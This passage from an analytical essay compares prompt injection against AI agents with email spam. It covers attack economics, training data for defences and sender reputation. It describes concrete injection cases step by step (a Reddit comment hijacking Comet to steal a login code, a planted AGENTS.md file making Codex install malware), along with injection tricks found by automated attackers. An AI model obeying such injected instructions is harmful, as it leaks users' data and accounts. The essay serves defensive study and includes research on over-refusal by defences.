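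An attacker can focus on one agent and still hit people in bulk. Millions of people may use the same agent, built on the same model, so a page that fools it for one of them may fool it for many. The attacker can spend weeks studying that agent, then put the resulting attack on a web page, where it reaches everyone whose agent reads the page.

| Attack | Effort to write it | Whom it can reach | Do early victims protect later ones? |
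|---|---|---|---|
| Pill advert | Low | Millions of people | Yes, within hours |
| Business email compromise | High | One person or company | Hardly ever |
| Bug report written for one project's agent | High | One project | Hardly ever |
| Web page written for a popular agent | High | Everyone whose agent reads it | Only if somebody notices |

Some evidence suggests that one attack can work on many victims. The four models that paid in Zscaler's test came from two developers, Meta and Google, so the attacker did not need to know which model a visitor was using. But most models didn't pay. When Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 GitHub attacks on five models, they reported successes against only one, a small, fast model that carried out 19% of them. Removing the hidden comments before the model read the text stopped even those. An attack written for one agent may not work on another, but an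 attacker who picks a popular agent could still reach many users.

When many agents are built on the same model, the same injection success rate can also correspond to very different risks. A 0.2% rate could mean that every reader of every malicious page has a 1 in 500 chance of being attacked successfully. It could also mean that one injection design in 500 works on nearly everybody and the rest work on nobody. In the second case, an attacker with access to the same agent can test designs in private and publish only the one that works. The truth is probably somewhere between the two, and the closer it is to the second case, the less protection a low average rate provides.

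Putting an attack on a public page can help the defender. If thousands of agents start sending small payments to the same address, the company that runs them can notice and block the page for everyone. The page may also stay up for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues retrieved copies of some pages from a year earlier, and about two-thirds of those copies already contained an injection. Hardly any of the injections in the study were attempts to steal data, though.

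The defender gets much less help from users, however. About 70% of the injections in that study were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, so the user would never have seen them. A website can also show the injection only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else. In the spam example, one recipient in 1,000 reported the advert, and the provider reacted after 20,000 deliveries, when it had 20 reports. If only one user in 100,000 noticed that something had gone wrong and reported it, agents would have to read the injection two million times to produce 20 reports.

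### The attacker's break-even

An attempt is worth making if the chance of success multiplied by the value of a success is more than the attempt costs. In the Storm campaign, about one email in 12 million led to a sale of just under $100. In round numbers, the most a spammer can afford to spend on each email is:

1 in 10 million × $100 = $0.00001

For an agent with access to somebody's accounts, suppose that one attempt in 500 succeeds and a success is worth $1,000. These figures are illustrative, as nobody has measured what criminals earn from agents. The most an attacker can afford per attempt is:

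0.2% × $1,000 = $2

An attacker who spends two dollars on a target spends 200,000 times as much as a spammer who sends a copy of an existing message for a thousandth of a cent. Two dollars can pay for a language model to research the target, write a message for it and revise the message a few times.

The same calculation gives the success rate below which an attack stops paying, which is its cost divided by the value of a success.

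| Attack | Value of a success | Cost per attempt | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill advert | $100 | $0.00001 | 1 in 10 million |
| Injection, cheap attempt | $1,000 | $0.01 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Injection, tailored attempt | $1,000 | $2 | 1 in 500 |
| Business email compromise | $123,000 | $100 | about 1 in 1,200 |

The BEC row uses the average loss in the FBI's figures and a guess that each email takes $100 of work. Criminals don't keep the whole loss, so the real break-even rate is somewhat higher.

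Spammers made so little profit per message that filters could put many of them out of business by blocking slightly more mail. If a defence halved the success rate of the tailored injection to 0.1%, the attacker could still spend up to $1 on each attempt without losing money. The success rate would have to fall to 1 in 100 million before an injection was worth as little to the attacker as a pill advert was to a spammer.

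The illustrative figures may well overstate what an attacker would earn. The site that Zscaler found asked for $3, not $1,000, and at a 0.2% success rate each visit would be worth about half a cent. That is still hundreds of times the value of a spam email, but there are far fewer agents that can make payments than email addresses. At half a cent per visit, an attacker who spent $1,000 developing a page would need well over 100,000 agents to read it to recover that cost, compared with 500 agents at $2 each.

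This may be why there have been so few serious attacks so far. Google's explanation is that attackers weigh the effort against the likely gain, and until recently injections were difficult to write and compromised AI systems often failed to follow the attacker's instructions reliably. Another possibility is that capable attackers have tried and mostly failed, and then the low numbers would be good news about the defences. The measurements can't rule this out, but most of the attempts on the open web were so simple that it seems more likely that few capable attackers have tried. If so, the small number of attacks in 2026 is a poor guide to how many to expect once agents routinely handle money.

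### Cheaper tailoring

In targeted fraud, much of the cost of an attempt is the time spent learning about the victim and writing something convincing. Suppose a success is worth $1,000 and a criminal spends an hour on each target, at $20 an hour. The attack breaks even if 2% of attempts succeed. If a language model can do the same work for ten cents, the break-even rate falls to 0.01%, and many targets that were not worth an hour's work become worth attacking.

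The evidence that AI is making tailored attacks cheaper is suggestive but thin. The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its 2025 report, and found 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. With no earlier figure for comparison, this count can't show a trend, and it depends on victims recognising that AI was involved. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, the report describes criminals using AI to produce convincing personalised conversations at scale, including for business email compromise (BEC). Google says that attackers have begun automating their work with AI agents and that this is lowering the cost of attacks, but it published no measurements. Bertiger and Wescott noticed that the scam emails they examined had the typical design of AI-generated messages. Neither the FBI nor Google estimated the cost of a tailored attack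 before and after language models.

There is better evidence that automated tailoring works on agents. OpenAI's automated attacker already does the work that a human would otherwise do to tailor an attack. Criminals can't see the target model's reasoning as OpenAI can, but they can use a model to test and revise injections against a product they have paid for.

When messages are easy to tailor, copies also become harder to group, since a model can write each message from scratch instead of filling in a template. Defenders would then have to group attacks by features that are harder to vary, as the banks did in the Oregon case. Zscaler similarly linked the ten GitHub projects through the one account the attacker used for all of them.

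## Are there enough labelled examples to train defences the way spam filters were trained?

There are plenty of labelled injections, but hardly any come from attacks on real users. Researchers and developers make most of them by writing attacks, or training a model to write them, and then testing whether an agent follows the injected instructions. These examples are better than spam reports in some respects, but thousands of them can be the same attack in different words.

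| | Spam reports | Injections found in the wild | Manufactured injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many? | Millions a day | Thousands found so far, few of them harmful | As many as the developer will pay for |
| Who gives the label? | The person who received the message | Usually a researcher | A program that checks what the agent did |
| How soon? | Within minutes or hours | Weeks or months later, or never | Immediately, before the product's release |
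| Does the text alone settle it? | Usually | Often not | It doesn't have to, because the agent's action settles it |

### Who notices the attack?

Spam filters got their labels from people who saw an unwanted message and clicked "report spam" to get rid of it. But the victim of an injection usually sees only the agent's summary of a page, and most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of the page that browsers don't display.

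How soon a victim notices an attack depends on what the attacker wanted. A resignation letter sent to the chief executive would be noticed within hours. Stolen tax documents are still in the mailbox, so the user might never learn of the theft, or might learn of it only when somebody files a false tax return. By then the agent may have read hundreds of other emails and web pages. The company that runs the agent could search its records for the one that contained the injection, but only if somebody suspects an injection.

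Few labelled attacks are available from real use. Nakibly and Babo found only 43 in a month of GitHub posts. Paul Graham trained his first filter on almost a hundred times as many spam messages, all from his own mailbox.

### The same sentence can be a task or an attack

Suppose an agent reads an email that contains the request "Please send the signed lease to the address below by Friday." If the user has asked the agent to summarise new mail, it should mention the request and send nothing. If the user has asked it to deal with whatever the landlord needs, and the landlord wrote the email, it should send the lease. If a stranger wrote the same words with a different address, sending the lease is what the attacker wants.

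The sentence is the same in all three cases, so the correct label depends on the user's request and the facts about the sender. Spam filters rarely had this problem, because an advert for cheap pills is unwanted whatever the recipient is doing.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small model to remove injections from text before an agent reads it. Injections are nearly always commands, but the filter can't delete every command because agents need some of them. For example, AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks for testing agents, includes an email that lists somebody's to-dos for the week. So the researchers gave the filter the user's request along with the text, and trained it to delete only commands unrelated to the request. Across several benchmarks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from over 40%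 to about 2%, and the agents' usefulness fell by about 1%. The researchers did not test attacks that a computer had optimised against the target.

Knowing the user's request helps less when the attack fits the request. In March 2026, OpenAI described an attack, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that uses an email about a restructuring. The email gives the reader's assistant permission to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. It mentions a meeting the previous Thursday and places this instruction among ordinary office tasks, such as finishing some job descriptions and checking a budget. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked for deep research into the day's emails, including every source that might have information about the new employee process. An email about employee records looks relevant to that request.

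This is why OpenAI compared classifying such emails to detecting a lie. The email is an attack because its claims are false. To label it correctly, a classifier would have to know whether the meeting took place and whether the company has such a compliance system, and the email doesn't contain that information.

This may be a little too pessimistic. A careful assistant doesn't need to know whether the compliance system exists, because strangers shouldn't be able to set its permissions by email. A classifier could learn to flag emails that try to set them. The attacker could then leave out the sentence about permissions, but the assistant might be less likely to comply without it.

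### A contest to collect attacks

A public contest run by Microsoft and several partners tested both halves of that trade-off. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated email assistant that anyone could try to hijack. A participant wrote an email, which went into an inbox with harmless ones. A simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about them. The attack succeeded if the email got past a defence and made the assistant send a particular message to a particular address.

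Participants knew which defence they faced. The main ones were:

- a text classifier that Microsoft uses in its products
- a language model acting as a judge, which read each email and decided whether it contained an injection
- TaskTracker, which compares the assistant model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails
- spotlighting, which marks the email text so that the assistant can tell it apart from the user's request
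- all of these together

Over two rounds lasting about 13 weeks, 839 people made 461,640 submissions, of which 208,095 were unique. This is a very large collection for the field, but Gmail blocks 461,640 emails in about three seconds.

Fewer than 1% of submissions in the first round succeeded completely. That rate makes the defences look stronger than they were, because teams could try as often as they liked. In one scenario, the email also had to make the assistant find a profit forecast in another message and send it out. When the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, 60% of the teams that tried this scenario eventually beat the text classifier, 32% beat the judge and 17% beat all the defences together. Across all scenarios, successful teams failed an average of 89 times before first beating the classifier and 506 times before first beating the judge. The organisers strengthened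 the defences for the second round, and no team got past all of them when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran the defences on every submission that had made the assistant send a message. The better version of the text classifier caught 68% of these attacks from the first round and 49% from the second. The judge caught 99% and 97%. So OpenAI's claim seems right about classifiers that look only at wording. A language model that reasons about an email can do much better, but it costs more to run.

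The contest also supports the idea that well-disguised attacks are weaker. In the first round, emails that the defences flagged made the assistant call its sending tool about 19% of the time, compared with 4% for emails that escaped detection.

Labelling the submissions was difficult even though the participants' job was to attack, because some of them had sent harmless emails to see how the defences reacted. The organisers could be sure that about 29,000 submissions were attacks, because these had made the assistant call its sending tool. They had a language model label most of the others, and told it exactly which message the attackers were trying to send. It still marked 17% of these as unclear in the first round and 43% in the second. The second-round participants faced better defences and weren't allowed to reuse earlier attacks, so more of them probably relied on social engineering,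 where an email hints at what the attacker wants without giving an order. If so, better defences also make attacks harder to label.

### Training a model to attack

OpenAI avoids much of the labelling problem by generating its own attacks, using an automated attacker against the agent in its Atlas browser. It trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that succeed. This suits attacks that take dozens of steps, because the reward can depend on the final result.

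When OpenAI retrains the agent, it concentrates on the attacks that still work. Staff also use records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards. If they see criminals using a new technique, they can imitate it and put it through the same process. According to OpenAI, the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports.

A more powerful successor, GPT-Red, followed in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain that sets of attacks from human testers and real incidents are small, so a model trained on them can learn those particular attacks and stay vulnerable to others. GPT-Red and the agents it attacks train against each other instead:

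1. The training software picks a task, such as researching something on the web, and one piece of content that the attacker may change, such as a single search result.
2. It gives GPT-Red a goal, for example to make the agent post a secret key to a website.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the agent, looks at what happened and revises it, often several times.
4. A check rejects attacks that break the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach.
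5. The agent does the task with the final attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The agent earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task.
6. Training updates both models, and the process starts again.

The label comes from step 5. The developer planted the attack, so nobody has to judge whether it is malicious, and a program can usually check whether the agent posted the key. This avoids the lie-detection problem, at least during training.

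GPT-Red is the best reply to the claim that agents lack the labels that spam filters had. People who built spam filters had to wait for a spammer to send something and for a recipient to report it, but OpenAI can generate an attack before any criminal thinks of it and repeat it with variations as often as it likes. It can also read the agent's reasoning to see why an attack worked, whereas spam filter designers never knew why a recipient had bought what an email advertised. OpenAI used about as much computing power for GPT-Red as for the reinforcement learning of its recent main models.

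### Thousands of attacks, a few tricks

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent gets safer as the number of generated attacks it trains on grows. Two published attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, each attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith produced 7,132 successful attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, again by reinforcement learning, then tested both copies on 40 different tasks with three kinds of attack that neither copy had seen.

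The copy trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. It failed on 47.5% of the tasks under the most effective of the three attacks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

The researchers suspect that PISmith found a few tricks and kept reusing them. One common trick is to tell the agent that the user's task is finished and a new one has begun. Another is to present the attacker's command as an item on a to-do list, so it looks like part of the work. Both generators had a feature meant to encourage variety, but it measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of versions of the finished-task trick may learn nothing about the to-do list trick.

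Repeated training examples did less harm to spam filters because the next spam message was probably much like the last thousand, so each extra copy helped the filter recognise later ones. An agent has to resist attacks that nobody has sent yet, and another copy of a trick it already resists adds little.

The test is small, though, and the two percentages correspond to 19 and 11 hijacked tasks. If two equally good defences each faced 40 tasks like these, chance would produce a gap of eight or more hijacked tasks about one time in twelve. The researchers repeated the comparison in three other set-ups, using a different model, a different training method or both. The larger collection did worse in two of them, by one task and two tasks, and better in the third by one task. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the researchers chose these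 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained model, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary tasks.

He and colleagues also built a generator that earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a trick that isn't already in its collection. Agents trained on its attacks did best in all four set-ups, with worst-case rates between 2.5% and 20%. But its collection was also the largest of the three, so the result could be due to variety, quantity or both. The comparison between PISmith and RL-Hammer is more informative, because there the agents trained on the larger collection did worse.

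Two results cited in *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) also suggest that the variety of training examples matters. In the first, researchers added machine-generated attacks to a model's training. Most of these attacks followed two templates, and the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The second comes from a study of jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. With the same number of training examples, models trained on a wider range of techniques resisted unseen attacks better. This is the cleanest evidence that variety helps, though it concerns jailbreaks rather than prompt injection.

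Damianakis and Psounis use a catalogue of 132 ways to construct an injection and have a language model try each one against the target. The search therefore covers every entry but misses any trick that isn't in the catalogue.

OpenAI ran into the same problem. When Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against a single agent, it often settled on a narrow group of strategies. They got more variety by training it against many agents with different weaknesses, because a trick that worked on one often failed on another. Large developers can therefore reduce repetition, but the number of attacks they trained on doesn't measure how varied those attacks were.

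### Harmless text that resembles an attack

A filter also needs harmless examples, especially ones that look suspicious. Researchers call it over-defence when a detector flags harmless text merely because it resembles an attack.

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a benchmark called NotInject to measure how often detectors mistake harmless text for injections. They compared known injections with ordinary text to find words that are much more common in injections, such as "ignore". Then they had a language model write 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words, and checked them by hand. In a typical example, a programmer asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning. The open-source detectors of the time classified fewer than 60% correctly, when guessing would have got about 50%. One leading detector gave the word "ignore" so much weight that the rest of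 the sentence had little effect on the result.

The earliest spam filters made the same mistake by looking for particular words. Graham's filter avoided it by learning from thousands of good messages as well as spam. Li and Liu did something similar with manufactured examples. They tested their detector on every word and word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it wrongly flagged. Then they had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts using those words and added the texts to the training data. The new detector averaged more than 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary text and NotInject.

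Some newer filters raise even fewer false alarms. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), two general safety filters flagged none of the NotInject sentences. A third, Granite, flagged 1.77% of those with one suspicious word and 10.62% of those with three. These filters screen for harmful content of all kinds, so a low rate of false alarms doesn't show how many injections they would catch.

A defence can easily do well on either misses or false alarms, but doing well on both is much harder. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) added a detector to his open-source tool. This caught many more attacks on one benchmark but raised false alarms on NotInject from 3 sentences to 13. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested their defences on 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron. Office email is full of requests to send or forward things. The text classifier that had missed many attacks raised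 no false alarms, while the judge that had caught nearly everything flagged 5% of the emails. All the defences together flagged 10%.

The consequences of a false alarm also matter. Email providers can move a suspicious message to the spam folder, where the user can still find it. A detector that protects an agent often throws away the whole document, including the information the user wanted. He and colleagues found that one detector, PromptGuard, cut successful hijacks under one attack from 46% to almost zero. However, the agent then completed only 16% of its users' tasks, about half as many as under the same attack with no defence.

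Training the agent itself can have a similar effect. When He and colleagues trained a Llama model to copy recorded examples of good behaviour, using attacks from PISmith or RL-Hammer, the model resisted attacks better but completed only about 16% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%. OpenAI rewards its agents only when they resist the attack and also finish the task, because an agent that gives up whenever a document looks suspicious will score well on resistance alone. *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the trained model's general capabilities were unaffected, and that OpenAI also tested whether the model had begun refusing legitimate requests.

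### Does manufactured training carry over to real attackers?

OpenAI's results are encouraging, though the company did all the testing itself. They suggest that manufactured attacks, whatever their other weaknesses, are not necessarily less effective than human ones. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from an earlier public contest, which GPT-Red had not trained on. It reports that GPT-Red found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants.

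The training also helped against human-written attacks. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from that contest against GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, none succeeded, though the grading software mistakenly counted one as a success. But the contestants had written those attacks for older models, and might have found others that worked if they could have practised on GPT-5.6.

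In a harder test, the team left whole categories out of training: agents that write code, some sets of tasks in other areas, and the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these categories, though grading errors may have lowered the scores somewhat. So the training carries over to unfamiliar attacks, but not completely.

The remaining risk comes mostly from what the developer didn't think to include. GPT-Red can try millions of wordings, but people decide which parts of an agent's surroundings it may tamper with. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that humans may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic found that when it trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text the user had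 pasted in. Anthropic could correct this because it also tested pasted text. If an attacker finds a route nobody has tested, the first labelled example will have to come from a real victim, who probably never saw the injected text.

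## Can an agent judge content by who sent it, as a mail server does?

An agent can judge some kinds of content by who sent it, though less reliably than a mail server can. It can usually tell which website or company a piece of text came through, but it often can't tell who wrote the text, and the writer is the one who might be attacking.

Eric Lawrence works on SmartScreen, a Microsoft service that blocks websites with bad reputations, and people often ask him whether it could protect agents too. In *AI Injection Attacks* (2025), he wrote that Microsoft should and does block agents from known-bad sites, but that this is "wildly insufficient". SmartScreen looks for phishing, malware and technical-support scams. New bad sites appear all the time, and he thought it very unlikely that anyone would currently recognise a site as the source of a prompt injection attack.

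The alternative is to let agents visit only known-good sites. Lawrence says no list of trustworthy sites exists. SmartScreen's closest equivalent is a list of high-traffic sites, which it treats as unlikely sources of the threats it looks for. Many of those sites carry comments, adverts and snippets of text from elsewhere, any of which could contain an injection.

An agent that kept to popular sites would meet fewer injections. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates among the 10,000 most popular domains and much higher rates beyond the top 100,000, though job and shopping sites had raised rates even when they were popular. Site operators had written 80.6% of the injections in their web archive, while 17.6% were in material that outsiders had placed on a platform, such as job adverts, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts. But hardly any of these injections were attempts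 at theft, and the archive mostly leaves out social networks, where strangers write much of the text.

### What a good reputation depends on

A mail server can trust a large pharmacy chain's message because the chain would lose a lot by abandoning its domain name, it has a long record, and SPF, DKIM and DMARC show that it is responsible for the message. Most other content that agents read lacks at least one of these three.

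| What the agent reads | Is the identity costly to replace? | Is there a history to check? | Did the identified party write the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Somewhat, since a new domain starts with little trust | Yes, large providers keep one | Usually |
| Web page | Yes for an established site, no for a new one | Some | Partly, as adverts and comments come from others |
| Comment or shared document | Yes for the platform, but an account is often free | The platform has one, but the agent may not see it | Not the platform |
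| Code repository | An account is free | Often, and it is public | The owner wrote the code, but strangers write bug reports |
| Tool description | Often not | Usually short | Usually, but the publisher may change it later |
| Agent skill | Often not | Usually short | Usually |

Cheap identities are a bigger problem for agents than they were for email. Suppose a new domain costs $10. A pill spammer who can afford to spend $0.00001 per message has to send a million messages from the domain to cover its cost, and the domain will have a bad reputation long before then. The illustrative attacker who earns $1,000 from one attempt in 500 makes an average of $2 per attempt, and so could replace the domain after every five attempts and still break even. Five messages are too few to give a domain any reputation.

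### Strangers' words on trusted sites

Chaikin and Sahib (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, showed how one comment on the discussion site Reddit could hijack Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. Their demonstration went as follows:

1. The attacker posts a comment on Reddit with instructions hidden behind the site's spoiler feature.
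2. A user opens the page and clicks the button that asks Comet to summarise it.
3. Comet reads the comment along with everything else, and follows the instructions. It opens the user's Perplexity account page and copies the email address.
4. It starts a login to Perplexity, which emails the user a one-time password. The user is already logged in to Gmail, so Comet opens the inbox and reads the password.
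5. It posts the address and the password as a reply to the original comment.
6. The attacker reads the reply and takes over the Perplexity account.

The attack used only Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail, and it sent the stolen data out through Reddit, so limiting the agent to reputable sites would not have prevented any step.

Perplexity released a fix two days after hearing about the flaw in July 2025, but the researchers found it incomplete. They thought a later version had solved the problem and published their findings on 20 August, then discovered that the flaw was still not completely fixed. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib wrote that their later discoveries in other products showed that the whole industry was at risk.

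Reddit has some information that would help, such as the age of the commenter's account and the votes on the comment. But Chaikin and Sahib found that Comet passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request. An agent that receives a page this way can't make use of the commenter's record, because it can't reliably tell where the comment begins.

Shared documents have the same weakness. Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* describes 14 attacks that researchers presented in 2025 against assistants built on Google's Gemini model. The researchers put instructions in a shared document, an email or a calendar invitation, and got the assistants to steal information from an inbox, connect the victim's computer to a video call and control devices in the home. Google's name on a document or invitation gives no information about the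 person who wrote it. *Research: We Need a Same-Origin Policy for AI Agents* describes a milder case on another respectable site. A software engineer tired of automated recruiters added a line to his LinkedIn profile telling AI bots to reply with a recipe for flan, and one did.

On code-sharing sites, people who post on a well-regarded project may have no connection to its owner. In a test described in NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary*, the AI coding assistant Cursor refused a command that the company's researchers had planted in a bug report, but it installed a malicious package they had put in a proposed code change.

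Some coding tools leave this judgement to the developer by asking, before they work on a project, whether to trust its folder. Gal Weizman of Forever Security told Help Net Security, in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), that refusing makes the tool unusable, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". His team had reported flaws that let a file in a malicious project read the rest of the computer's disk. Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports, citing this prompt. They are right that a developer who trusts a folder has accepted some risk, but the prompt appears before the developer has had much chance to read the files, so the answer gives the agent very little information about who wrote them.

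A reputable company can also direct agents to a package or domain that it doesn't own. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt to guide AI agents. Researchers examined 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. On 120 of them, or about 2%, these files pointed to software packages or domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and published packages that notified them when installed. A Fortune 500 company's system installed one within an hour, and a few dozen more installations followed. A criminal could have registered the same names, and agents would have found the malicious packages by following a respected company's own documentation.

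### Tools and skills

Agents also read descriptions of the tools they can use. Many of these tools come from MCP servers, programs that provide tools to agents through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. The model relies on a description to know what a tool does and when to use it, so an attacker who publishes a tool can put instructions in its description. Skills are packages that teach an agent a task, and they consist largely of instructions the agent is supposed to follow, sometimes with code.

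Reputation looks most promising for judging tools, because every tool has a publisher and somebody usually chooses to connect it. So far, though, these publishers are harder to identify than those of ordinary software. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that Ox Security, which sells security products, had examined 542,207 pieces of open-source software between July and October, including MCP servers, skills and packages from npm, the main public library of JavaScript code.

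| Ox Security's finding | Share |
|---|---|
| npm packages with an identifiable source owner | 93% |
| MCP servers with an identifiable source owner | 70% |
| MCP servers running on the publisher's own infrastructure | 67% |
| MCP servers that were malicious in the first version Ox saw | 82% |

The last figure presumably covers only servers that Ox had flagged as suspicious, since otherwise most MCP servers would be malicious. In most of these cases, there was no clean earlier version to compare with. The 67% figure matters because outsiders can't check which code is running on somebody else's machine, and the publisher can change that code at any time.

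Ox's results also show why text needs checking as well as code. Prompt injection or tampering with tool descriptions appeared in 22% of flagged MCP servers, while 16% ran code on installation or loading, a common sign of ordinary malware. Among flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%.

Tool marketplaces do little to make up for this. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that Ox found no vetting by marketplaces across 15,465 listed MCP servers. Some servers used expired domains, so anyone who registered one could inherit the server's identity and whatever trust people had in it. Others ran through services people use to connect a home computer to the internet. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* reports that nine of 11 MCP marketplaces accept submissions without vetting.

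Skills are in a similar state. *Technical Report: Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found at least one critical security problem in 13.4% of the skills it examined. Many of these problems could be mistakes, but at least eight skills its researchers had confirmed as malicious were still on ClawHub, a public marketplace, when the report came out.

An attacker can also exploit a trusted name by imitating it. A malicious package can have a name one letter away from a popular one, and language models sometimes invent package names that an attacker can then register, as *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) explains. GitHub's reputation can help attackers too. The security company Apiiro found fake MCP servers there that offered to check users' points on cryptocurrency exchanges but installed malware. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You*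 (2026) reports that the attackers' wallets had received about $49,900 since February. This attack involved no prompt injection, but a publisher that can get people to install malware can also get them to install a tool with a malicious description.

### A file with no known sender

In October 2026, Forever Security reported finding a malicious file named AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Developers use that name for plain text instructions to coding agents. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but it contained instructions for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to install a malicious npm package. Forever's software blocked the installation.

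Nobody knows who sent the file. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* says the researchers assumed the browser had saved it from a compromised website, which a browser can do without a click. Operating systems ask the user to approve a downloaded program before running it, but they don't ask for approval to open a text file, because text is harmless until something follows its instructions.

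Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, and the Downloads folder counts as trusted once the user has worked there. So Codex obeyed the file because of its name and location. When the researchers repeated the attack, mostly with a harmless substitute for the malicious package, Codex complied in more than 90% of attempts. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the researchers also designed a different attack on Anthropic's Claude Code, which was harder to fool and complied about half the time.

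Forever's researchers argued that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. This seems too generous to the vendors. The operating system already treats downloaded programs as untrusted, and an agent's developer could do the same for instruction files in a folder that websites can write to. The researchers are right that users can protect themselves now by following the usual advice to avoid starting a coding agent in the Downloads folder and to read any instruction file that somebody else wrote. But about half of Forever's customers run an agent in that folder.

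### A famous sender

Alibaba Cloud meets all three requirements for a good reputation. It is one of China's largest cloud computing companies, it has a long record, and it is clearly responsible for its own systems. In December 2026 a developer reported that the company's official command-line tool had begun to return error messages with instructions for AI agents to send back the computer's login name and public internet address, along with the agent's model, current task and instructions.

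To check whether someone else might have inserted the text, the developer repeated the requests with a separate program, which confirmed that the responses came over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. One other forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour, but the company then confirmed it. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud described the messages as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop sending such information as prompts. Nothing suggests that any agent handed over the data.

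A reputation system would have given these messages a high score, and an agent that trusted the sender would have had no reason to refuse. But accountability had some effect. After one developer traced the messages to a company that couldn't abandon its name, the company promised within days to change. An anonymous attacker would have had no name to protect. Reputation seems better at getting well-known senders to stop than at blocking their first message.

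### Could a reputation system for agents develop?

An email agent can already judge messages by sender to some extent. An agent in a Gmail inbox reads mostly what Gmail's filters let through, and its developers can give it the result of the DMARC check for each message. They could also give it a list of people the user regularly writes to, and have it treat everyone else's messages with more suspicion. That would take little work and is probably worth doing, although an agent that ignored strangers altogether would be of little use to anyone who gets email from new customers.

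Authentication would still miss several kinds of attack. If a colleague forwards a stranger's message, it passes every check because the colleague did send it. A criminal who hijacks a supplier's mailbox inherits the supplier's good history, so a reputation score makes that attack more likely to succeed. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that text inside a message can make an agent misread who sent it, so the agent may get the sender wrong even when the mail server has checked it correctly.

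For tools, a publisher could sign each version with a private key, and the agent's software could refuse any version whose signature didn't match. Registries could check who the publishers are and record complaints. Parts of this exist, such as the health score that the Agentic AI Foundation shows for software projects, based on their contributors, development, popularity and security (AAIF's *AGENTS.md speaks UNIX, and you should too*). A few companies make most of the popular agents, so they could require signed tools, much as Google and Yahoo required bulk senders to authenticate their mail.

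Ox found that 82% of its cases were already malicious when it first saw them, which is encouraging. Mail servers give little trust to new domains. If agents similarly refused tools that had been public for less than, say, a month, many malicious tools would have to survive a month of scrutiny before they could do harm. Legitimate new tools would have to wait too. Attackers could respond by publishing a harmless version first and adding the malicious part later. The other 18% of Ox's cases, which became malicious later, suggest that some already do this.

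Signatures also have limits. Unmitigated Risk (2025) described how attackers changed the settings in genuine, signed remote-access software without invalidating its signature. Windows still trusted each altered copy because of the original certificate, and SmartScreen showed no warning. A tool's signature also doesn't cover what the tool later fetches from the web or a server. *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (2025) therefore argues that someone must examine a tool's description as well as its origin.

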